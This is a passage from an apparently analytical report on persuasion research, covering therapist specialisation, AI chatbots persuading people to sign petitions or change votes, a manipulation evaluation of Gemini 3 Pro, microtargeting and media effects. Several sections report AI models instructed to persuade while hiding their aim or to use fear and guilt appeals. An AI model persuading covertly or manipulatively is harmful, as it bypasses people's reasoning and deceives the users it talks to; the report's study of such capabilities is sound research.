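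That is an average of only ten patients per therapist, which makes each therapist's score very noisy. Coyne, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy*, attributed about 5 per cent of the variation in patients' depression after treatment to differences between therapists. If that share applies here, a score based on ten patients has a reliability of 5/(5 + 95/10), or about 0.34. Even if skill were completely general, scores in two areas might then correlate at only about a third. But using the same patients to score every area biases the correlation upward, because someone whose life improves for unrelated reasons may report progress on everything. It's hard to say which distortion is larger.

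*Are therapists uniformly effective across patient outcome domains?* (2016) came to the opposite conclusion five years later, using data from 5,828 patients in American university counselling services and 616 in Swedish clinics. A model with one general factor for each therapist fitted both datasets very well, and therapists who were effective in one area were also effective in the others.

The two papers' findings may differ partly because the papers measured different things. The American patients in the 2016 analysis completed one questionnaire with three parts, covering distress, relationships and performance in social roles. A patient who feels better will probably score better on all three. A general factor is easier to find when the tasks are alike, so finding one across three parts of one questionnaire is only weak evidence that skill at treating anxiety, for example, carries over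 to treating substance misuse.

The best evidence for real specialities comes from a randomized trial, *Effect of Matching Therapists to Patients vs Assignment as Usual* (2021). It assigned 218 patients either to a therapist chosen in the usual way or to one whose past results suited the patient's main problems. Researchers had identified each therapist's strengths and weaknesses from at least 15 earlier patients, across 12 areas such as depression, sleep and violence. Matched patients improved more, by 0.75 standard deviations on symptoms and functioning and by 0.50 on general distress, which are medium-to-large effects.

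*Therapist-Level Moderators of Patient-Therapist Match Effectiveness in Community Psychotherapy* gives details that make the result less clearly about specialities. Nearly 59 per cent of the matched patients got the lowest grade of match, a therapist with no recorded strength in the patient's main problems and no recorded weakness in any area. For them, matching mostly meant avoiding therapists with a bad record in something. Most therapists also had fairly flat profiles. Of the 48 in the trial, 35 per cent had no area of exceptional strength and 56 per cent had no area of weakness. This looks more like one general level of skill, with a few stronger and weaker areas, than a dozen unrelated skills.

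A therapist may also do well on one outcome and not on another with the same patients. In *Disentangling the Therapist Effect*, Janse, Geurtzen and colleagues (2024) compared 68 Dutch therapists who all offered the same brief treatment on symptom improvement, client satisfaction, number of sessions, referrals elsewhere and dropout rate. The correlations between therapists' results on these measures ranged in size from 0.01 to 0.32. Fewer than half of the clients had symptom scores from both before and after treatment, which probably weakened some of the correlations. Still, the therapists whose clients reported the most improvement did not reliably have the fewest dropouts. Political persuasion has a similar gap between changing what listeners say they think and changing what they do.

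### Real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the things that change attitudes also change behaviour. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults were paid to have a text conversation with an AI model. In the treatment groups, the model tried, without revealing its aim, to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, for causes including nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and better treatment of mother pigs. These conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

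People who said they were willing to sign had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition and click to sign. The researchers counted only those who finished as signers. They also asked everyone to rate their support for the petition and the organisation on 7-point scales before and after the conversation.

The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants. It combined five AI models with three kinds of instruction, making 15 conditions. One instruction told the model to give information about the petition's issue, another told it to give information about the organisation, and the third was a random pick from 200 persuasion prompts. The second experiment, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants and compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people on each and 2,000 in the control group. Six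 used a single technique:

- an emotional appeal
- a concrete plan for when and how to act
- encouragement to see oneself as someone who acts on their values
- a series of growing commitments
- imagining how one would regret not acting
- facts about what an individual's action achieves

The seventh strategy was to present facts about the issue, which earlier research had found to be the best way to change attitudes. In the eighth, the model received descriptions of all the others and could use any or none of them.

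| Result | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on signing | 12.8 pp | 19.7 pp |
| Effect on choosing the petition's organisation over another charity | 11.3 pp | 6.1 pp |
| Effect on signing: issue facts / other instructions | 12 / 13 pp | 16 / 20 pp |
| Correlation between effects on petition support and on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Correlation between reported learning and effects on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
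| Correlation between reported learning and effects on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The effects on signing were large. In the first experiment, the AI also raised the share of a bonus payment that people donated, by 4.9 percentage points. An effect on a tedious clicking task that raised money for the organisation was less robust, and could no longer be distinguished from chance when the team left out a petition on child poverty. All these actions required little money or effort, and people who were not being paid to chat might have ended the conversation early.

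The correlations come from comparing conditions. The team calculated one effect on attitudes and one on signing for each of the 15 combinations in the first experiment and each of the eight strategies in the second. The conditions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. Attitudes moved more in conditions where participants said they had learned more, but signing did not.

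### How much a correlation near zero can prove

The first correlation is based on only fifteen points, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. The second is based on only eight, and its interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.79. Both intervals include zero, but they also include a moderately strong positive relationship. Hackenburg and colleagues accurately say they found no evidence of a correlation, but the headline on one of their figures, that the effects "are uncorrelated", is stronger than the data support.

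Each condition in the first experiment had roughly 430 participants, so chance alone would typically shift its estimated effect on signing by about 2 percentage points. If the true effects of the models and instructions on signing differed by only a point or two, this noise could have hidden almost any relationship with their effects on attitudes.

In the second experiment, the published test for differences in signing among the eight strategies gave a value of 22.4. If the strategies were equally effective, the value would be about 7 on average, so roughly a third of the spread between them is probably noise. With that much noise, a perfect underlying correlation would tend to appear as about 0.83, even if the attitude effects contained no noise. That is just above the top of the interval, so a perfect correlation looks unlikely, but a moderate one is still plausible.

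The strategies also differed less in their effects on signing than in their effects on support for the petition. Effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, a more than tenfold difference, while effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. That narrow range would make a correlation between the two hard to detect, even if the strategies that changed minds most also tended to win slightly more signatures.

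The evidence about information is stronger because it compares large groups rather than a few data points. In the first experiment, facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for randomly chosen prompts, but produced no more signatures. In the second experiment, the same approach was among the best for changing attitudes and came last for signing, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Facts can therefore get people to act, but they don't have the advantage over other approaches that they have in changing attitudes.

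The type of fact may matter too. In the separate contest in which AI raised more in donations than professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues told the model to explain what a gift would achieve rather than argue about an issue. Claim density may therefore predict success poorly when the goal is action, even though it predicted success well in the British policy debates.

### Persuading and mobilising

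Political scientists distinguish between persuading people, in the narrow sense of changing their opinion, and mobilising them, which means getting people who already agree to act. This report counts both as persuasion. The petition results fit the distinction well. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. The team did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main results. A check suggested that the pattern did not arise simply because supporters had little room to move up the scale.

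If people sign a petition once their support for a cause outweighs the bother of signing, an opponent who moves from 2 to 4 on a 7-point scale has changed their mind a good deal but still has no reason to sign. A supporter who starts at 7 may never have heard of the petition, or may have meant to sign and forgotten. That person needs a link, a reason to sign today and perhaps a plan, but no change of opinion. A conversation about the next step therefore suits the supporter better than the new facts that suit the opponent. The average effects on attitudes and on signing then depend largely on different people, so they can vary separately even within the same conversations.

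This supports Druckman's warning that behaviour does not always follow from attitude. It less clearly suggests that different persuaders would excel at changing attitudes and at changing behaviour.

### Could one persuader be best at both?

The petition experiments compared instructions and AI models, not human persuaders, and the conditions differed mostly in method. If the best method for changing minds differs from the best method for winning signatures, a persuader could be best at both only by recognising which task they face and switching methods. Asha, for example, could beat Ben and Chloe at both by giving facts to the sceptic and a plan to the sympathiser. To find out whether people like Asha exist, researchers would have to correlate the two outcomes across persuaders. The first experiment had only five AI models and the second only four, too few to show much about that correlation.

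The combined strategy, which could mix techniques freely, is the closest to a persuader who switches methods. It had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 pp, compared with 21.2 pp for concrete plans and 20.6 pp for growing commitments. Participants who talked to it also reported feeling the effects of most of the techniques. These results fit the idea that flexibility helps, but the evidence is weak. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the difference between two strategies would typically vary by around 2 pp by chance, so a lead of 2.5 pp could easily be luck.

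Facts about the issue changed attitudes more than the combined strategy did. This is weak evidence against an all-round persuader, because every model in the experiment, including those that used facts, was instructed to get the petition signed, and any change of opinion was a by-product. A fair test of flexibility would ask the same persuader to change the listener's opinion on one occasion and to get a signature on another, and let it choose its method each time. The petition experiments asked only for signatures.

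Humans may find it harder to change methods. Coyne and colleagues studied 30 therapists who had each treated depressed patients with both cognitive-behavioural therapy, which is directive and focuses on patterns of thought and behaviour, and psychodynamic therapy, which is less directive and explores emotions and relationships. On average, the two worked equally well. About 53 per cent of the therapists got similar results with both, while 47 per cent did better with one, by between 0.21 and 0.65 standard deviations. All of them had training and close supervision in both methods, so untrained people would probably find it harder to switch. If persuaders are like these therapists, roughly half could change methods with little loss of effectiveness, and the rest would be less effective when they had to use their weaker method.

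Testing this directly with human persuaders would take many conversations, because a signature is a yes-or-no outcome and therefore a noisy measure of skill. If about 30 per cent of listeners sign, each conversation has a noise variance of about 2,100 in squared percentage points. If persuaders' true effects on signing have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points (a variance of 9), each persuader would need about 230 conversations for their score to reach a reliability of 0.5, plus a further set to measure their effect on attitudes. The elite debaters in the earlier experiment averaged 18 conversations each.

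## Does the best persuader change with the issue or the audience?

There is plenty of evidence that persuasive effects differ by issue and audience. This doesn't mean that persuaders specialize, because they could still rank in the same order across issues and audiences. There is less evidence about rankings, and most of it compares messages instead of people.

### One AI model in nine settings

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an AI can manipulate people, meaning influence them by bypassing their ability to reason. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments on its Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, personal finance and health, each in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

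Listeners first gave a view on a 0–100 scale by rating a policy, dividing an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or choosing between a strong food supplement with side effects and a gentler one. The team then randomly assigned each listener to one of three groups. Two groups chatted with a model that had a hidden goal. In one, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other it had instructions not to deceive. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the results measure the AI's persuasive effect relative to one-sided reading, not its total effect.

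Afterwards the team counted the listeners who began opposed to the side the AI or the cards favoured and then crossed the midpoint of the scale. Among the other listeners, it counted those who moved at least half of the remaining distance towards that side. The shares below come from the team's counts.

| Share of listeners (per cent) | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents who crossed the midpoint** | | | |
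| Cards | 31 | 35 | 46 |
| AI told not to deceive | 46 | 62 | 41 |
| AI told to manipulate | 49 | 65 | 55 |
| **Others who moved much further the same way** | | | |
| Cards | 47 | 17 | 58 |
| AI told not to deceive | 55 | 42 | 50 |
| AI told to manipulate | 56 | 49 | 59 |

Compared with the cards, the AI did best in finance, then policy, then health. In health, the AI told not to deceive strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

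Listeners also received two offers with apparently real consequences. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up or stake part of a bonus payment. The AI's lead was smaller on these offers. In finance, about 62 per cent of people staked bonus money after talking to the manipulative version, against 52 per cent after reading cards. In policy, 40 per cent agreed to sign a petition, against 34 per cent. In health, neither version of the AI reliably changed how people responded to either offer.

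Much of the variation between domains comes from the cards. The manipulative AI strengthened the views of fairly similar shares of listeners in finance (49 per cent) and health (59 per cent), but the cards did so for 17 per cent in finance and 58 per cent in health. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards were focus-group reviews, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions, and people may have found the reviews more convincing. People may also change their minds about supplements more easily than about investments. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't separate these explanations.

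The AI may also have been a worse persuader on health. Listeners rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive on that topic, and the team suspects that built-in medical safeguards made it stick rigidly to its instructions. If so, a model with different safeguards might do relatively better on health than on policy, and the ranking of the two models could change with the topic. The team tested only one model, so it could not check whether this happens.

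The closest comparison to a ranking of persuaders is between the two versions of the AI. The manipulative version did at least as well as the other on all four outcomes in all three domains. On most outcomes the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, and the largest, for opponents in health, was 14 percentage points. The size of the advantage therefore varied considerably with the topic, but the order never reversed. This is weak evidence about how different persuaders compare, though, because both versions were the same model with different instructions and so had the same underlying abilities.

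### Differences between countries

Akbulut and colleagues also compared countries. They found a significant difference in 22 of 24 tests comparing India with the UK or the US. The UK and the US were more alike, with no significant difference in 7 of the 12 reported comparisons. They conclude that results from one country may not generalise to another.

These tests are weaker evidence about persuasion than they seem, because they pooled people who talked to the AI with people who read cards, then compared how often each outcome occurred in each country. In policy and health, Indian participants agreed to sign petitions, see advisers and give up money more often than British ones, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Indian participants may have been readier to say yes to any offer, whether they had talked to the AI or read the cards. Showing that the AI itself was more or less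 persuasive in India would require subtracting the card result from the AI result in each country and comparing the differences.

A similar caution applies to *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), in which people talked to an AI that argued for a leading candidate. The experiments took place around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, with more than 5,800 participants according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*. In the US experiment, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model told to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to their stated political preferences, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

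The AI shifted candidate preferences in all three countries, and the effects were larger than video advertisements usually produce. It was more effective with people who initially opposed its candidate, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, and factual arguments worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities. PsyPost reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

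These are good reasons to think that AI persuasion isn't peculiar to American voters. But the three elections had different candidates, so if the AI did better in one country, that might only be because the candidate was less familiar or fewer voters were committed. The audience clearly matters, since opponents moved more than supporters. But to find out whether the best persuader in Warsaw would differ from the best in Wisconsin, researchers would have to test at least two persuaders in both places.

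### Campaign advertisements

Researchers struggle to collect enough conversations from each human persuader to rank persuaders reliably on each issue. Advertisements avoid this problem because researchers can show the same one to thousands of people. If one advertisement works best on everyone, a persuader gains little from knowing the audience.

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In 29 weeks between March and election day, they showed a nationally representative sample either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. Viewers then reported how favourably they saw the candidates and how they would vote.

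The average advertisement moved favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 1.2 pp on a 0–100 scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 pp, which was indistinguishable from zero. Coppock and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect on favourability between attacks and positive advertisements, official campaigns and outside groups, closely fought and safe states, or the primaries and the general election, or among Democrats, Republicans and independents. They also repeated seven advertisements in different weeks, and each worked about equally well every time.

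The finding that effects are small everywhere is solid, but the finding that they are much the same everywhere is less certain, because the experiments could detect only differences that were large relative to the effects themselves. The estimated gap between attack and positive advertisements was 0.017 points, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.11 to 0.07. Since the average effect is only 0.05, one kind could be at least twice as effective as the other. The standard deviation of effects across experiments was 0.07, larger than the average effect. One of the four formal tests, which looked at favourability with viewers split by party and by type of state, rejected the idea that all the effects were equal.

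Coppock and colleagues explain convincingly why other researchers might see specialisation where there is none. Their weekly estimates ranged from nearly −0.5 to 0.43 points (the upper figure is corrected in the paper's *Errata*). If journals had published only the statistically significant weeks, readers would have seen one impressive success in October and three failures, and might have tried to explain why the October message worked when it did. But chance could have produced most of the variation between weeks.

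A larger archive gives a better idea of how much advertisements differ in their effects. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* covers 617 advertisements that American campaigns, all Democratic or left-leaning, tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. It removes the variation expected from chance to estimate how much the true effects vary.

| Races | Average effect on vote choice (pp) | Standard deviation of true effects (pp) |
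|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The standard deviation is around half the average, so it is common for an advertisement to be 50 per cent better or worse than the typical one. In absolute terms, the gap is a point or less in most races. Much of the disagreement about whether the choice of message matters comes from some people thinking of the relative difference and others of the absolute one. Half a point matters to a campaign that reaches millions of voters, but we can be fairly sure that no advertisement in this collection would have been extraordinarily persuasive with the right audience.

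There is also some evidence in the archive that the best approach changes between elections. Research assistants coded each advertisement for features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts. Some features were associated with larger effects in the 2018 races but did not predict success in comparable races in 2020. Voters may have responded to different things in the two elections. But no feature explained much of the variation in either year, and weak correlations often disappear in new data even when nothing has changed.

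### Predicting which messages work

If persuasive messages shared recognisable features, experienced campaigners should be good at identifying which messages persuade. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested whether they are in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They collected 172 real campaign messages on 21 issues, including cannabis, student debt and border security, and measured their effects on 23,167 people. They also asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

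Political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would be persuasive, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Members of the public overestimated how persuadable other people were. After the researchers adjusted for this, the professionals had no meaningful advantage, even though 91 per cent said they worked directly on messaging. More experienced professionals and experts on the issue did no better than their colleagues.

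The messages on any one issue may have differed so little in their effects that there was little to predict. That would be a simpler explanation for this result than that persuasion depends on the details of each case. The experiment collected 67,215 responses, or at most about 390 for each message. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 30, chance alone would typically shift the estimated effect of each message by about 1.5 percentage points. That is as large as the true spread among the 2018 advertisements and several times the spread in the 2020 presidential race. With estimates this noisy, even someone with perfect judgement would be scored wrong on many of the comparisons.

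Many political professionals presumably have a reputation for being persuasive, but they don't seem to be good at judging in advance how persuasive a written message will be. They may be better at reacting to a listener in front of them, a skill this test did not measure.

Forecasters did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, a study of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. It asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to predict how well each message would work on Democrats and on Republicans. Their forecasts were correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, so some expertise in predicting messages does exist. But every group overestimated the effects, especially on Democrats, on whom the messages had little effect.

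### Tailoring as a test

Matching messages to listeners offers a more direct test of whether the best message depends on the audience. Suppose message A moves Democrats by 8 pp and Republicans by 2, and message B moves both groups by 4. If the groups are equal in size, A is better on average, by 5 pp to 4. A campaign that sends A to Democrats and B to Republicans gets an average of 6 pp, a gain of 1 pp over sending A to everybody. If B moved Republicans by only 1 pp, A would be best for both groups and the campaign would gain nothing by targeting, even though Democrats were four times as easy to move. In general,

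gain from targeting = average effect when each audience gets its own best message − effect of the message that is best on average

If a campaign knew the effects of its messages perfectly, tailoring them to the audience would help when the best message varies across people and make no difference when one message is best for everyone. Tailoring could never do worse than sending everyone the same message, because the campaign could always choose to do that.

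In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues came close to running this calculation on real people. Microtargeting means choosing messages for people based on detailed personal data. According to MIT News, the team first tested many video advertisements about an immigration bill and a universal basic income on more than 23,000 people. They used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. Then they showed each of more than 5,000 new people the advertisement that had done best overall, a random one, one the model had chosen for them, or only basic information about the policy.

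Choosing each person's advertisement by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using more characteristics, up to four, was no better. The benefit differed substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller still in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. Using new participants in the second round makes the result more credible, because an advertisement that did well only by chance in the first round would have lost its advantage.

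So the best message did depend on the audience, at least sometimes. But if one characteristic captured all of the benefit, the audiences that mattered were a few broad groups, whereas Socrates' classification of souls might suggest that every listener needs their own speech. The two parties also wouldn't necessarily have different best persuaders. One campaign team chose all the targeted messages, and someone like Asha who knew which argument suited which party could be the best persuader of both.

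### When tailored messages do worse

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) got a less encouraging result in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, where an AI wrote the messages. During the survey, they fed participants' answers about characteristics such as age, gender and party into GPT-4, which then wrote messages of about 200 words. One group got messages tailored to their real characteristics, a second got messages tailored to false ones, and a third got the best untailored message GPT-4 could write. A control group provided the comparison.

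| Persuasive effect (pp) | Tailored to real traits | Tailored to false traits | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, accurately tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones, and on two of the four issues they were clearly less persuasive. Messages that GPT-4 tailored to nine characteristics were no more persuasive than those it tailored to one, and no single characteristic was more useful than the others. People aged 46 or over were more persuaded by tailored messages than younger people were, but the researchers found no such difference by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion.

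On two issues, the tailored messages were less persuasive than the generic one, which is a sign that GPT-4 tailored badly. If it had known how each group would respond, it could have done as well by sending the generic message. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have had inaccurate ideas about what particular groups believe, or may have reduced each group to a stereotype that put its members off. They also consider whether the best arguments depend on the issue and not the audience. The experiment can't show whether everyone responds to the same arguments or people differ in ways GPT-4 doesn't know.

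Other studies have also found little or no detectable benefit from having AI tailor messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring them nor turning them into a conversation worked detectably better than a single generic message. Hackenburg's team found only a small benefit from personalisation in a much larger experiment covering 707 political issues.

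### What counts as personalisation

Other studies, however, suggest that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. They tailored messages to psychological traits, including personality, moral values and whether someone is motivated more by gains or by avoiding losses. They concluded that personalised messages from ChatGPT and its predecessor were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones.

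In their first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for an "extraverted and enthusiastic" person and one for a "reserved and quiet" person. The 120 participants rated their preference within each pair on an 11-point scale and then took a personality test. More extraverted people leaned further towards the advertisement for extraverts, with a standardised coefficient of 0.40, meaning that each standard deviation of extraversion went with a shift in preference of 0.40 standard deviations. Preferences also matched personality for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. In a repeat with 471 people the coefficients were smaller, at 0.29 for extraversion, 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness. Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

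Matz's team disagrees with Hackenburg and Margetts about which traits matter. In a published letter, Teeny and Matz argued that a null result was to be expected from simple demographic data, rather than rich psychological profiles. Hackenburg and Margetts answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information but rarely know a voter's personality. They agreed that other methods might well find a benefit. This part of the disagreement is open because nobody in the exchange had tested both kinds of trait in one experiment.

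The choice of comparison probably explains more of the conflict. In the iPhone studies, people chose between an advertisement that suited them and one that suited their opposite. Hackenburg and Margetts compared a suitable message with a generic one. Their data would support either conclusion, depending on the comparison. On NATO, the accurately tailored message beat the falsely tailored one by almost 5 pp but lost to the untailored one by almost 3 pp. The comparison with the generic message shows whether tailoring is worth the trouble, because an advertiser who didn't know the audience would send that message, not one designed for somebody else.

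A slope like the one in the iPhone studies doesn't show that the best advertisement changes with the audience, either. Extraverts may like the extravert's advertisement more than introverts do while both groups prefer it to the alternative, in which case it makes sense to show it to everyone.

Preferring an advertisement is also different from being persuaded by it. Participants in the iPhone studies said which advertisement they found more effective, but nobody measured whether they wanted an iPhone more than before. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found an advantage for personality-matched political advertisements, but it measured how persuasive people thought the advertisements were. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues,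 2025), found that warning pop-ups did not remove the advantage. Ratings like these may track attitude change to some extent, but the professionals who were so poor at predicting which messages would work were also, in effect, rating how persuasive the messages seemed.

Some evidence for tailoring comes from the right comparison, with the best single message, and measures choices instead of ratings. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* examined messages that encouraged people to buy efficient light bulbs. The best single message, about energy independence, led to an average energy intensity of 1.88, where lower is better. Choosing the message according to each person's 20 most informative characteristics cut that to 1.84. With ten characteristics, the improvement was only from 1.87 to 1.86. Each 0.01 corresponds to a saving of at least half a per cent in energy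 use, so even the larger gain amounts to a few per cent at most.

More data helped with light bulbs but made no difference to the advertisements about immigration and basic income. Feedback may partly explain this. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling products on Facebook can see who bought them and keep improving its targeting, while a political campaign seldom learns whose mind it changed. Persuaders who never find out whether they succeeded have little chance to learn which message suits which listener, even if the best message differs for each one.

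## How much depends on the medium and on getting a hearing?

Typing slowed the human persuaders in the Hackenburg experiment. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, or 34 words a minute. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater could have spoken more than 200 words in that time. If listeners respond mainly to the number of claims they hear, a spoken contest might have a different winner, because it would no longer favour fast typists. Asha, for example, might be the most persuasive person in typed chat but only average on a doorstep.

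Instead of ranking the same people in several media, researchers have mostly put the same message into two media and compared the average effects.

### Text, video and voice

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 short clips. The first used political advertisements on subjects such as the minimum wage, and the second used popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each clip, they randomly assigned participants to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or see neither.

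| Difference (standard deviations) | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video against transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, transcript against nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

People who watched Bernie Sanders call for free public college were surer that he had said it than people who read his words, but only slightly more likely to agree with him. Video added 2 or 3 points to agreement on a 0–100 scale, assuming a standard deviation of 30. That is a small gain, but the transcripts also had a small effect, so the video advertisements were about twice as persuasive as their transcripts. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a transcript is poor writing, and that a proper article might have closed some of the gap.

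Video's advantage over text was similar across clips. If video adds about the same amount to every message, the most persuasive message in writing is also the most persuasive on video. However, the team's model pulled the estimates for individual clips towards the average, which makes them look more alike than they do in the raw results. The experiment also compared finished messages rather than people's skills, and someone who writes well may perform poorly on camera.

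The 1960 debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon is the famous example of a ranking that reversed with the medium. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* recounts that radio listeners were sure Nixon had won and television viewers were sure Kennedy had. But people chose whether to listen or watch, so the two audiences may have differed before the debate. The same article reports that Druckman later found that viewers relied more on the candidates' personal traits than listeners did. That difference could reverse a ranking if one speaker had better arguments and the other had better presence, but the evidence comes from a single pair of speakers.

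Other older comparisons are hard to interpret. In a Dutch trial of an online obesity-prevention programme, *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention*, the video version reduced body mass index and energy intake relative to a control group, while the text version reduced only energy intake. The article concludes that video worked better, but one version can pass a significance test and the other narrowly fail it even when the two differ very little.

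Conversation seems to add about as much persuasive effect as video does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the 707-issue experiment by Hackenburg's team, talking to an AI was 2.9 to 3.6 percentage points (pp) more persuasive than reading a single message from the same model. This implies effects of about 7 pp for the message and 10 pp for the conversation. The smaller experiment on theories of political persuasion may have missed a gain of this size.

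*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested the common claim that good persuaders are good listeners. Trained canvassers held ten-minute video conversations with 1,485 Americans about lower, in-state tuition fees for unauthorised immigrants. The experiment randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgmental listening. The story changed attitudes for at least five weeks. The listening made people less defensive and improved their opinion of the canvasser, according to Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025), but the story worked just as well without it.

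In this experiment, the canvassers who were better liked were not more persuasive. But all the canvassers were trained professionals, and even those who did not practise special listening were presumably polite, so a persuader who interrupts and sneers might do worse.

The ranking of humans and AI systems seems most likely to change in speech. An AI can send 300 words of text in a second, but it has to speak at a pace people can follow, and an AI slowed to human typing speed and message length did no better than coached debaters. AI systems seem to keep their fact-heavy style when they talk. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a voice experiment, an AI with a side to argue used evidence in 88 or 98 per cent of conversations, depending on the side, compared with 73 per cent when it had no side. A spoken contest between people and AI would show whether that style still wins at a human pace. Hackenburg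 and colleagues expect that rapport and a persuader's standing may count for more in courtrooms and negotiations than in typed chat, although they cite the video and listening experiments as reasons to doubt that the difference is large.

### Friends and strangers

The persuaders and listeners in the Hackenburg experiment were strangers, and the team warns that AI may not have the same lead over people the listener already knows and trusts. They cite research on friends who texted each other about voting in the 2018 US midterm elections as evidence that relationships can make messages unusually effective. That research measured turnout, so it is better evidence that friends can get each other to vote than that they can change each other's opinions.

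A friend has several advantages over a stranger in persuading you. You open a friend's messages, and you know whether they have been right before and whether they have anything to gain. They already know what you care about, and if the first conversation goes badly they can try again next week. In the equation from the first section, this is a persuader-by-audience interaction with an audience of one. Ben may be the best person to persuade his sister, but that advantage won't help him persuade other people.

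There could still be a general ability, because some people may be better than others at earning trust. But it would show up over months, and a 14-minute typed conversation hardly tests it.

### Believing that the partner is a machine

Listeners also respond to what they think they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments with Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI chatbot, and others believed it was another participant. In both cases a language model wrote the replies, following instructions to argue against the person's initial position.

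People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. There is little point in arguing with a partner that can't change its mind, and people who don't argue back don't remind themselves of the reasons for their own view.

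The topics were light, and people may defend a view on abortion or immigration no matter who attacks it. Still, the result suggests that part of an AI's persuasive effect can come from listeners' beliefs about AI, an advantage no human could gain by practice. In the Hackenburg experiment, 294-word replies that arrived within a second must have strongly hinted to many listeners that their partner was an AI.

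Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. That fits Tomaino's explanation, because a reader of a single message has nobody to argue with, so there is less for the label to change.

### Getting a hearing

All these experiments start with a listener who has agreed to take part. Outside them, a persuader has to reach a person, get that person to pay attention, change their view, and have the change last long enough to matter. A simple model multiplies the steps:

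influence = people approached × share who engage × change per conversation × share of the change that lasts

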